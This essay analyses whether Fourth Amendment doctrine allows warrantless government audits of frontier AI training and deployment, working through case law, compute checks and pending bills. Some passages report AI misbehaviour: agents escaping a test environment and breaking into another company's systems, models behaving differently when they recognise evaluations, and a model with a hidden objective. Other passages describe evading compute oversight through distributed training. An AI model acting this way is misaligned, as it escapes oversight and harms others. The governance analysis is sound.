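# Can regulation alone justify warrantless government audits of frontier AI training and deployment?

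## What the Fourth Amendment requires of government inspections

The Fourth Amendment limits officials' power to search private places and take private papers. It applies to inspectors checking compliance with regulations as well as to police looking for evidence of a crime, so it would apply to a federal programme for auditing the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Two exceptions to its usual requirements rest partly on regulation. Police may search a car without a warrant, in part because cars are so heavily regulated, and inspectors may enter the premises of a few closely regulated trades on similar reasoning. No court appears to have decided whether either exception could support AI audits, so lawyers have to infer an answer from cases about apartments, warehouses, cars and junkyards.

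Four technical terms describe what an audit would examine. A training run is the long computation in which a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Compute is the amount of processing a computation takes, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations. Model weights are the internal numbers that a training run produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines. Deployment is the release of a trained model for use by the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff.

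A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators often identify one by training that uses more than 10^26 operations. An invented statute, the sample power, gives the legal rules something definite to work on. It lets a federal inspector, without notice and without a judge's order,

- (a) enter a data centre that is training a model above 10^26 operations;
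- (b) copy the compute and training records;
- (c) test the model before its release; and
- (d) read the deployment logs, which record what users ask a released model and what it answers or does.

These intrude on different interests, and a court could uphold one and strike down another.

### Searches, warrants and probable cause

The Fourth Amendment's first clause protects people's security in "their persons, houses, papers, and effects" and forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Its second clause allows a judge to issue a warrant only on probable cause, backed by an oath, and requires the warrant to describe the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized. Neither clause states when officials need a warrant. On a strict reading, a search is reasonable only if a judge has approved it, while a looser reading allows a court to find a search reasonable without a judge's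 prior approval. Justia's *Scope of the Amendment*, an annotated guide to the constitutional text, traces how the Supreme Court moved back and forth between these readings, at one point reversing itself twice in three years. By 1992 the strict reading no longer usually prevailed. Warrants remain the general rule in criminal investigations, but exceptions have multiplied, especially for administrative searches (inspections to check compliance with regulations), and that trend favours a government auditor.

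These requirements apply only if the official has carried out a "search". In its early cases, the Court looked for a physical trespass. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), officers had used an electronic device to listen to a man's conversations in a telephone booth, and the Court held that they needed a magistrate's approval first, even though they had acted with restraint. Courts took their test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion in that case, under which an official conducts a search by intruding on an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognise as reasonable.

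The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reaffirmed that test in June. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained about two hours of a man's phone-location records from Google, and the government argued that this was too little data to amount to a search. The Court disagreed, reasoning that where the Amendment applies, it applies whatever the quantity or quality of the information. The recordings in *Katz* itself had lasted only 18 minutes. Copying one small file instead of a whole archive therefore does not help an AI inspector show that no search took place. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that six justices found a search, but one of them, Justice Gorsuch, did so on different grounds. He regards the *Katz* test as hopelessly indeterminate and would ask whether officials had gone through a person's "papers and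 effects".

A warrant is a judge's prior written permission for a search. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court restated the usual conditions for a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A "neutral and detached magistrate" must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the place holds such evidence. The warrant must also define the search narrowly enough, for example in space and time, to prevent general rummaging. The Court left the lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case met those conditions.

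### How inspections came under the Amendment

For a long time, it was doubtful that the Fourth Amendment applied to government inspectors. Some early courts confined it to criminal investigations, and in *Frank v. Maryland* (1959) the Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, the conviction of a homeowner who had refused to admit a health inspector who had no warrant. The Court reversed its position in 1967, in two decisions issued on the same day.

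The Supreme Court case *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) arose from a routine annual inspection of a San Francisco apartment building in November 1963. The manager told the inspector that the ground-floor tenant, Camara, was living in the rear of the premises, which the inspector believed violated the building's occupancy permit. Camara refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. He refused again two days later, and a third time when two inspectors cited an ordinance that let city employees enter any building "at reasonable times". The city then prosecuted him for refusing, an offence that carried up to six months in jail.

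The majority in *Frank* reasoned that home inspections touched only the edge of what the Amendment protects, since the inspector was not looking for evidence of a crime. In *Camara*, the Supreme Court accepted that a routine inspection is less hostile than a police search, but found it "surely anomalous" to protect people fully only when they are suspected of a crime. Housing codes were also enforced with criminal penalties, as Camara's own arrest showed.

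The part of the opinion that is more useful for drafting an audit power explains what a warrant adds. An occupant facing an inspector at the door cannot tell whether the code calls for an inspection of those premises, how far the inspector may lawfully go, or whether the inspector has proper authority. A magistrate can check each point without reopening the policy decision to inspect the area. The Supreme Court held that "broad statutory safeguards are no substitute for individualized review", particularly where the occupant can invoke them only by risking a conviction. The operator of a data centre could probably confirm an inspector's credentials with a telephone call, but an engineer at the gate could not settle whether "training records" include the developer's source code, which a judge could decide beforehand.

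San Francisco also argued that public safety demanded inspections without warrants. The Supreme Court did not doubt that the inspections served the public, but it asked whether requiring a warrant would be likely to frustrate the purpose of the search, and nobody had claimed that it would. The Court left room for emergencies, citing older cases on unwholesome food and contagious disease. Under this reasoning, the gravity of the risk from an AI training run cannot by itself justify an audit without a warrant. The government would have to show why getting a warrant would defeat the audit.

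The Supreme Court turned next to businesses in *See v. Seattle* (1967). The owner of a locked commercial warehouse had refused to admit a fire inspector who was making a routine city-wide canvass. The trial court imposed a suspended $100 fine, and the Washington Supreme Court affirmed, suggesting that places of business get weaker protection than homes. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a business owner also has a constitutional right to be free from unreasonable official entry on private commercial property. Donohue gives historical support for this holding in *The Original Fourth Amendment*, arguing that the Amendment already covered warehouses and places of business when it was adopted.

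In *See*, the Supreme Court compared inspections to administrative subpoenas, which are an agency's written demands for documents. A subpoena must be limited in scope, relevant and specific, and a company can have a judge review it before facing any penalty for refusing. The justices reasoned that it would be odd to put those limits on a written demand but none on an inspector who enters the building.

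Three qualifications in the opinion bear directly on AI audits:

- Officials may reasonably inspect business premises in many more situations than private homes.
- The justices did not question licensing programmes that require an inspection before a company operates a business or markets a product. Testing an unreleased model, part (c) of the sample power, looks rather like an inspection of that kind, although the sample power as written attaches it to no licence.
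- Because surprise can be crucial to a business inspection, the justices left open whether an agency might get its warrant before anyone has refused entry. An agency that wants to arrive unannounced does not, for that reason alone, have to arrive without a warrant.

Justice Clark, with two colleagues, dissented from both decisions. Clark predicted "boxcar warrants", identical except for the street number and printed in pads of a thousand, which magistrates would sign as a matter of course. Clark also expected mass refusals. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants had turned inspectors away in 2,540 of 16,171 visits, while San Francisco, whose ordinance compelled entry, had fewer than ten refusals in a year. Frontier AI involves few developers and few sites, so the worry about volume has little force there. The concern that judges will approve warrants automatically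 if they don't require suspicion is harder to dismiss, and the value of an administrative warrant depends on whether judges examine the scope and authority of each inspection.

### The administrative warrant

Clark objected to the compromise in the second half of *Camara*. The Supreme Court rejected the tenant's argument that an inspector should need probable cause to believe that the particular dwelling violated the code. It held that probable cause for an inspection exists if the building is selected under "reasonable legislative or administrative standards," which may be based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the whole area. An administrative warrant is thus a judge's permission to inspect a site because a reasonable plan selects it, even if nobody suspects a violation there.

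The Supreme Court reached that result by weighing the need for inspections against the intrusion. City inspections had a long history of public acceptance, and no other method was likely to find hazards such as faulty wiring, which are invisible from the street. The inspections were also neither personal nor aimed at evidence of crime. This reasoning only partly fits frontier AI. The point about hidden hazards applies well, since nobody can read a model's training records from outside the building, but AI audits have no long history of public acceptance. Compute records are hardly personal, though deployment logs can be intensely so, and a court might well approve a plan-based warrant for the records and refuse one for the logs.

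Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains that the Court struck down warrantless workplace-safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) but accepted that the government could get a warrant by showing that a general administrative plan had selected the business. By the same reasoning, a judge would probably accept site selection based on a published plan to audit every site above 10^26 operations at fixed stages of training.

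The lower standard applies only to inspections, however, and a court may refuse to apply it to a criminal investigation presented as an inspection. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, reports that in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison in Texas denied an administrative warrant for an immigration raid on a business. Edison called the proposed search "inherently criminal" because employers can now face criminal penalties for hiring unauthorised workers. This is one magistrate judge's ruling, and read broadly it is hard to reconcile with *Camara*, where the housing code also carried criminal penalties. A narrower reading, that the standard depends on the purpose of the search, is consistent with both. Even on that reading, a statute that made false compute reports a crime and authorised inspections to find them would invite the same objection.

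### Removing the judge and removing the suspicion

The warrant requirement means that a judge must approve a search, and probable cause, in its ordinary criminal sense, means that the government must have grounds for suspicion. An exception may remove one requirement without removing the other.

| Kind of search | Does a judge approve it first? | Do officials need suspicion of this place? |
|---|---|---|
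| Ordinary criminal search | Yes | Yes, probable cause |
| Inspection under an administrative warrant | Yes | No, a reasonable plan is enough |
| Police search of a vehicle under the vehicle exception | No | Yes, probable cause |
| Inspection of a closely regulated business | No | No, if the scheme meets set conditions |
| The sample power | No | No |

Some searches require no warrant but still require some suspicion. In *Griffin v. Wisconsin*, a 1987 case about searches of probationers' homes, the Supreme Court found that the "special needs" of probation made a warrant impracticable, partly because a magistrate, rather than the probation officer, would decide how closely to supervise the probationer. The Court found that those needs also justified replacing probable cause with a lower standard of "reasonable grounds".

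The sample power removes both the warrant and probable cause requirements, so an exception that lifts only one cannot justify it. Even if a court extended the vehicle exception to data centres, the inspector would still need probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime was inside, which a routine audit lacks. Only the rule for closely regulated businesses lifts both requirements. An administrative warrant already lets an agency inspect without suspicion, so the government needs an exception only if it also wants to inspect without a judge's approval.

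A court reviewing the sample power would have five questions to work through:

1. Is each part of the audit a search, and whose privacy does it invade?
2. If it is a search, does the reasoning about regulated vehicles extend to a training run or a deployed model?
3. If not, is frontier AI a closely regulated industry?
4. If it is, does the inspection scheme meet the conditions that stand in for a warrant?
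5. If the power fails at either of the last two steps, what lawful route to the same information remains?

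## What access AI audits ask for, and who can demand it today

Auditors of frontier AI ask for several kinds of access, which expose different things. A developer risks little by showing how many chips it used, but a great deal by handing over a model's weights. Deployment logs mostly expose information about users, who take no part in the audit. A court deciding whether an audit is a search would need to know what the auditor takes and from whom.

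*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need non-public information, including model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. The proposal covers the whole company because a model can do harm even if only the developer's staff use it, and because weak security can let thieves steal a model.

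The proposal has four assurance levels for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. If they are right, a legislator who justifies intrusive access by the need to catch a lying developer is relying on an assurance that no audit can yet give.

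| What the auditor takes | What it can verify | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and training records | Whether a run crossed a legal threshold and matches the developer's description of it | Model size, amount of data, training methods, sometimes other projects |
| Entry to a data centre | Whether the declared chips exist and are running the declared work | Security arrangements, and other customers' equipment if the site is shared |
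| Answers to test queries | How the model behaves when someone asks it to do something | Unreleased abilities, and clues that help a rival copy the model |
| Weights and internal activity | Signs of behaviour that the model's answers conceal | The developer's most valuable trade secret |
| A place inside the company | How staff make safety decisions and whether they follow their own policies | Conversations, plans and disputes among staff |
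| Deployment logs | How people use the model and whether its safeguards work in practice | Users' private questions and documents |

Some of this exposure is avoidable. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI tool summarise what the company cannot share directly. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Those arrangements are good evidence that deep access can work, but they are weak support for compelling it because companies mostly agree to them.

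The same proposal defines a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is within a year of the best. The sample power instead uses a fixed count of 10^26 operations. A count is easier for an inspector to check and for a judge to apply, but it will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

### How a compute audit would check a declared run

A compute audit checks how much computing power a developer used, where and for what, so that officials need not rely on the developer's word about a training run. Much of the check is arithmetic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

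An inspector could apply the formula as follows, with figures invented for the example.

1. The developer declares that it trained a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 50,000 chips for 70 days.
2. The inspector multiplies 6 by N and D and gets 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.
3. The inspector estimates the same quantity from the hardware. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, then 50,000 chips running for 70 days also perform about 1.2 × 10^26.
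4. The inspector compares the declared figures with records that would be hard to falsify together, such as chip purchases, electricity bills, the log of jobs on the machines and the copies of the model that engineers saved during training.
5. The inspector accounts for the remaining time. If the same chips were busy for 140 days, the declared run explains only half of their work, and the developer has to explain the rest.

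The formula describes the main stage of training. Later stages need their own count, and so do models that use only some of their parameters on each token.

The first three steps need only documents and arithmetic. An on-site inspection helps with the fourth, since an inspector can count the chips and check whether the job log matches the machines. The fifth step is the most intrusive because it covers projects that may have nothing to do with the declared run. An agency could therefore do most of a compute audit by sending a written demand for records, and a company can challenge such a demand before a judge. To justify arriving unannounced, the agency would need evidence that a developer could alter the records, or move the work elsewhere, in the time that a demand or a warrant takes.

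### Training that a site inspection could miss

The check also assumes that the inspector knows where the training is happening. This is a safe assumption for the largest data centres, which Rahman notes use too much power and are too big to hide from grid monitoring and satellite images. It is less safe when training is spread across many small sites.

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates over links that carry more than 400 gigabits a second, so developers put the chips in one place. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites average their changes and continue. Combined with compression, this could in theory let a large training run work over connections of less than 100 megabits a second, a speed typical of home broadband.

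Rahman simulated a well-funded developer who wanted to avoid detection. No site could hold more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the limit in the most restrictive proposal Rahman found, and the run had to finish within two years. The simulation discounts the raw number of operations twice:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

The factor η covers what the developer loses by spreading the work over slow connections. The factor χ covers the further loss that arises because small sites have little memory, which pushes the developer towards a model too small for the amount of training it gets. C_quality is the amount of computation that one well-designed central run would need to produce an equally good model.

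A developer using secret sites would need two of them and $1.6 million of hardware to reach the local equivalent of 10^24 operations. For 10^25, it would need 34 sites and about $31 million. For 10^26, the sample power's threshold, it would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the resulting model would be only as good as one from a central run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the computation.

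These are extrapolations from smaller experiments, and Rahman expects the techniques to improve. The costs rise much less steeply if each site can be larger. Even so, the results suggest evasion is a more serious problem for thresholds of 10^24 or 10^25 than for the one in the sample power. Rahman's remedies are mostly ways to find hardware: registering clusters above a set speed or memory size, tracking chips, examining company accounts and encouraging whistleblowers.

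A power to enter known data centres adds little to that search. A tip or purchase record that leads officials to a hidden site may well give them grounds to suspect that site in particular. With enough evidence of a crime, they could ask a judge for an ordinary warrant.

### How much of the model a tester needs to see

Developers resist opening their models to auditors because access can reveal trade secrets and private information. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access helps an auditor. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes in information from the audited model and is used to answer one question about that model.

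The experiment varied three resources: access, data and compute. Access began with the model's output alone, then expanded to include its raw scores, and then its hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output. Data was the number of queries the auditor could make. Compute was the size of the auditor's probe and is unrelated to the 10^26 threshold.

For each combination, the researchers trained probes of several designs, tested them on examples not used in training, and kept the best score. They then looked for combinations that scored equally well. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, a company and an auditor can trade access for queries.

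| Audit question | Models audited | Queries | Probe size, in parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
| Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access, especially to the early hidden layers |
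| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | The first hidden layer of access, with modest gains from data and compute |

Scores for the first task measured the average error in the estimated gap, and scores for the other two measured how well the probe separated honest from dishonest responses. When the researchers tested the lie detectors on kinds of lie missing from the training examples, deeper access did not always help, but a larger probe still did.

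Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the four language models were far smaller than a frontier system. A better probe might also need fewer resources. The numbers therefore don't show how many queries a frontier audit needs, but they do undermine the assumption that more access always makes a better audit. An inspector who wants to know whether a model treats two groups differently may need little more than the right to ask it many questions. That right may not be enough to catch a developer who substitutes false answers. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send it queries did not.

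Part (c) of the sample power lets an inspector "test" an unreleased model, without distinguishing between querying the model and examining its weights. A narrower clause would allow queries by default and require the inspector to give a reason for examining the weights. Queries also carry risks, since outsiders have used them to extract training data, copy models and get around safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the company, and deployment logs

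Voluntary access can be very narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

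An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, is at the other extreme. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes evaluators with "employee-like access". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. An evaluator who attends meetings can learn things that records would not show, such as whether managers overruled a safety team. But such broad access is hard to describe in a warrant. If a statute forced a company to admit a government evaluator indefinitely, the company could argue that this was general rummaging.

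Deployment logs record what a model does when nobody is testing it. This evidence matters more as models get better at recognising evaluations, because a model that behaves well under test may behave differently with customers. Logs could show whether users have found a way around a safeguard or whether an agent has entered systems it had no permission to use.

The logs also contain the medical worries, legal problems and unpublished business plans of people who never dealt with the inspector. An agency could reduce this exposure by asking the developer for counts of particular events, or by having software summarise the logs before any official reads them, but part (d) of the sample power doesn't require either step.

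### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. As Rahman summarises it, the Act requires transparency and incident reports, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the models, and sets penalties of up to $1 million.

According to Goyal and colleagues, developers must report only "critical safety incidents", which the Act defines in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in did not meet that definition.

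New York's RAISE Act overlaps with California's law. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states already require developers to publish a summary of their test results, a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards describing each frontier model's abilities and dangers. Anthropic presents the regular use of independent evaluators as a step beyond those laws. On these accounts, neither state requires developers to give anyone access to check what they disclose.

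Illinois has gone further with its AI Safety Measures Act, which will require annual audits by private auditors from January 2028. A state that compels a private audit may still face a constitutional challenge if the auditor counts as an arm of the government.

### What Washington can demand without a statute

The federal government has so far gained access mainly through agreements with AI companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

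An executive order of 2 June then called for a voluntary testing framework. Companies may submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release, and the threshold for inclusion is classified (Goryachev 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), but Fortune reported that the White House would not publish it (*‘Baffling’*, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Semafor noted that a company left out of the briefings would have to decide whether to join a scheme it had not seen.

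The government nevertheless has considerable leverage. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the outcome as licensing in practice. Pressure over a product's release may persuade a company to let testers in, but it doesn't give officials a right to enter a data centre. A company that gave in might later dispute whether it had consented.

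The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, takes its name from the term the administration now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories' companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Accord calls for four layers of oversight:

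- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which sets a deadline for the third layer. The company still chooses and hires the auditor, so the arrangement is much more like a financial audit than an inspection.

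### The three federal proposals

Congress moves slowly on AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Hashim and colleagues now count three serious proposals for frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ over who tests the models and what consequences the results have.

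Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the original **FRONTIER Act**, H.R. 9925, in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it combined independent audits and incident reports with uniform national standards meant to avoid rules that vary by state. Trahan's revised version is the least prescriptive of the three, as it relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

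Senator Adam Schiff introduced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would again do the verification. In September, Schiff had called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

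**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with support from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

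These differences affect the constitutional argument. The SAFE draft would send government employees into private companies, so a challenger would not need to argue that the evaluator acts for the state. The MONITOR Act's testing before release is easier to defend because it is tied to a licence, and the Supreme Court did not question such inspections in *See v. Seattle*. The revised FRONTIER Act involves officials less directly by using private verifiers, but a court would still ask how far the statute controls what those verifiers do.

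A judge would also want to know what happens when a company says no, which Hashim and colleagues do not discuss. The answer depends on five kinds of clause that anyone judging these bills should look for:

- **Entry:** whether an evaluator may come in over the company's objection, and at what hours.
- **Inspection:** which records, machines and models the evaluator may examine or copy.
- **Subpoena:** whether the regulator can demand documents in writing, and who enforces the demand.
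- **Warrant:** whether the regulator must, or may, ask a judge before entering.
- **Judicial review:** whether the company can challenge a demand before it faces a penalty for refusing.

The power to block a release does not settle any of these questions. Instead of entering by force, a regulator could deny a licence to a company that turns inspectors away, and a court would probably treat that denial differently from a fine for refusing entry.

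### Embedded evaluators and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November essay proposes basing legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators before any law required them, and Amodei cites this and other voluntary steps as evidence that the company is sincere about its proposals.

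David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. An established developer can bring this about by writing a test it already passes, or by supporting duties that cost it little but cost a smaller rival a lot.

An earlier draft bill from Anthropic partly supports the charge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers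 could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and that business interests had prevailed over safety.

The charge is less persuasive against embedded evaluators, because a company trying to protect itself would be unlikely to give outsiders an employee's view of its work. The cost of hosting them could still burden a small developer more, and a company that helps choose its evaluators could end up with friendly ones. To guard against such favouritism, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies.

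Regulatory capture is a political objection, and a court would not strike down an inspection just because the industry had lobbied for it. The objection does bear on consent, because Anthropic's willingness to admit evaluators does not authorise searching a competitor that refuses them. A law covering the whole industry therefore still needs its own constitutional basis.

### The sample power

The sample power introduced at the start appears to go beyond anything now in force in the United States. Its four parts match the kinds of access described above, except that none provides for a permanent evaluator inside a company.

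**(a) Entry.** The clause does not explain how the inspector knows a run has crossed the threshold, or what happens at a site shared with other customers.

**(b) Records.** The clause can be read narrowly, to cover only the figures needed for the arithmetic check, or broadly, to include source code, training data and the company's other projects.

**(c) Tests.** The clause does not specify whether a test means querying the model or examining its weights, and it does not make release depend on the result.

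**(d) Logs.** The inspector has no duty to remove names, take a sample or notify the users.

The statute also sets no limit on the frequency or hours of inspections, provides no plan for choosing sites, and gives the developer no chance to take objections to a judge before an inspection.

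## Deciding whether an audit is a search, and of whose privacy

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, and other laws deal with private snooping. Only a federal inspector can use the sample power, so all four of its clauses involve government action. It is less clear whether audits by the private auditors in the Illinois law and in two of the three federal bills count as government action, and a legislator might choose private auditors for that reason.

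### When a private auditor acts for the government

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal regulators had evidence that railway employees' use of alcohol and drugs was contributing to serious accidents, and made two sets of rules. One required railroads to test the blood and urine of certain employees after major accidents. The other allowed but did not require railroads to give breath or urine tests to employees who had broken particular safety rules. The railway unions sued, and the Court first had to decide whether a test by a private railroad was a government search.

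The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to both the compulsory and the optional tests. A railroad that tests because the law compels it to is an "instrument or agent" of the government. The Court also declined to treat the optional tests as a private initiative, because the regulators had encouraged them so strongly. The regulators had overridden state laws and union contracts that might have prevented testing, given themselves a right to the samples and results, and forbidden railroads to bargain away their power to test. They also required railroads to remove from the work in question any employee who refused a test.

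Suppose a statute requires a developer to hire an auditor and send the auditor's report to the state. The developer will argue that it opened its records only because the law required it to, just as railroads had to test employees after major accidents. The government can answer that the developer chose the auditor and agreed on the terms, much as listed companies choose the accountants the law requires them to hire. The result probably depends on the details of the statute. If it lists what the auditor must examine, fines the developer for withholding anything, and gives officials the underlying material as well as the report, the auditor looks like the state's agent. If it requires only a signed opinion and lets the developer and auditor decide the method, the developer's case is much weaker. This is an inference from *Skinner*, which involved companies testing their own employees rather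 than inspections of the companies themselves.

The developer's users are the people most like those employees. The unions went to court because the government was using railroads to search their employees. A developer that searches its users' conversations because an audit statute requires it would be in the same position as the railroads, and the users could invoke *Skinner* even if the developer did not object.

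An agency cannot avoid the Fourth Amendment by hiring a contractor. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Environmental Protection Agency paid a commercial photographer to photograph a factory, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated the photography as the agency's own act. Truly voluntary arrangements, such as Anthropic's embedded evaluators, fall outside the Amendment. Audits by the external auditors due to be hired by the White House's 31 December deadline probably do too, since the Accord behind the deadline creates no regulatory requirement. Those audits would start to resemble the optional railway tests if officials collected the reports and punished companies that declined.

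A finding of government action only means that the Fourth Amendment applies. In *Skinner*, the U.S. Supreme Court went on to uphold the tests even though they required neither a warrant nor suspicion of the individual employee. The Court reasoned that the rules defined when and how employees could be tested so precisely that a magistrate would have had almost nothing to decide, and that alcohol would have left the employee's blood while a supervisor applied for a warrant. An audit statute could be just as precise, but the risk of losing evidence would be harder to establish because training records last until somebody deletes them.

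### The company's buildings, papers and unreleased model

*See v. Seattle* established that companies have Fourth Amendment rights of their own. In *G. M. Leasing Corp. v. United States* (1977), tax officials were pursuing a man whose car-leasing company they regarded as his alter ego. Without a warrant, they seized the company's cars from streets and car parks and entered its office. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that seizing the cars was lawful, because it invaded nobody's privacy, but that entering the office was unlawful.

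A data centre is much more like the office. In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court traced the protection of business premises to the colonial period, when British revenue laws let officials inspect merchants' premises and goods.

The U.S. Supreme Court set limits on this protection in *Dow Chemical*. Dow ran a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan behind elaborate security. It let EPA inspectors in once, in 1978, but refused a second visit. The agency then photographed the plant from an aircraft with a mapping camera, flying as low as 1,200 feet, without asking for an administrative warrant. The Court held, by five votes to four, that photographing the open ground between the buildings was not a search. Dow had left its outdoor equipment visible from the air, and anyone with an aeroplane and a mapping camera could have taken the same pictures. But the Court also said that Dow plainly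 had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings, and that physical entry would raise "significantly different questions".

An agency looking for a large training run can therefore probably photograph cooling equipment and substations from above without conducting a search. The chips are indoors, however, and an inspection under clause (a) involves entering the building. Pointing a heat sensor at the building is a harder case. The Supreme Court recalled in *Chatrie* that thermal imaging of a home is a search even if it reveals nothing intimate, but that rule may not extend to data centres.

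Dow also complained that trade-secret law would have stopped a competitor from taking the same pictures. The Court thought this irrelevant because the agency wanted to regulate Dow, not compete with it. So a developer will not establish that an audit is a search merely by pointing out that its training methods are valuable secrets. The Court accepted that Dow might have a separate claim, for a "taking" of its property, if the government used the photographs to compete. A government laboratory that built its own model with methods an inspector had copied would expose the government to that claim.

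Under *United States v. Jones* (2012), a company can argue that an audit is a search without relying on privacy. Police had attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep and followed its movements for four weeks. The government argued that a driver has no privacy on public roads. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, did not need to decide that, because the officers had physically intruded on private property to get information. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) states the resulting rule that officials conduct a search if they obtain information "by physically intruding on a constitutionally protected area". This rule is separate from the *Katz* test, and meeting either is enough to establish a search.

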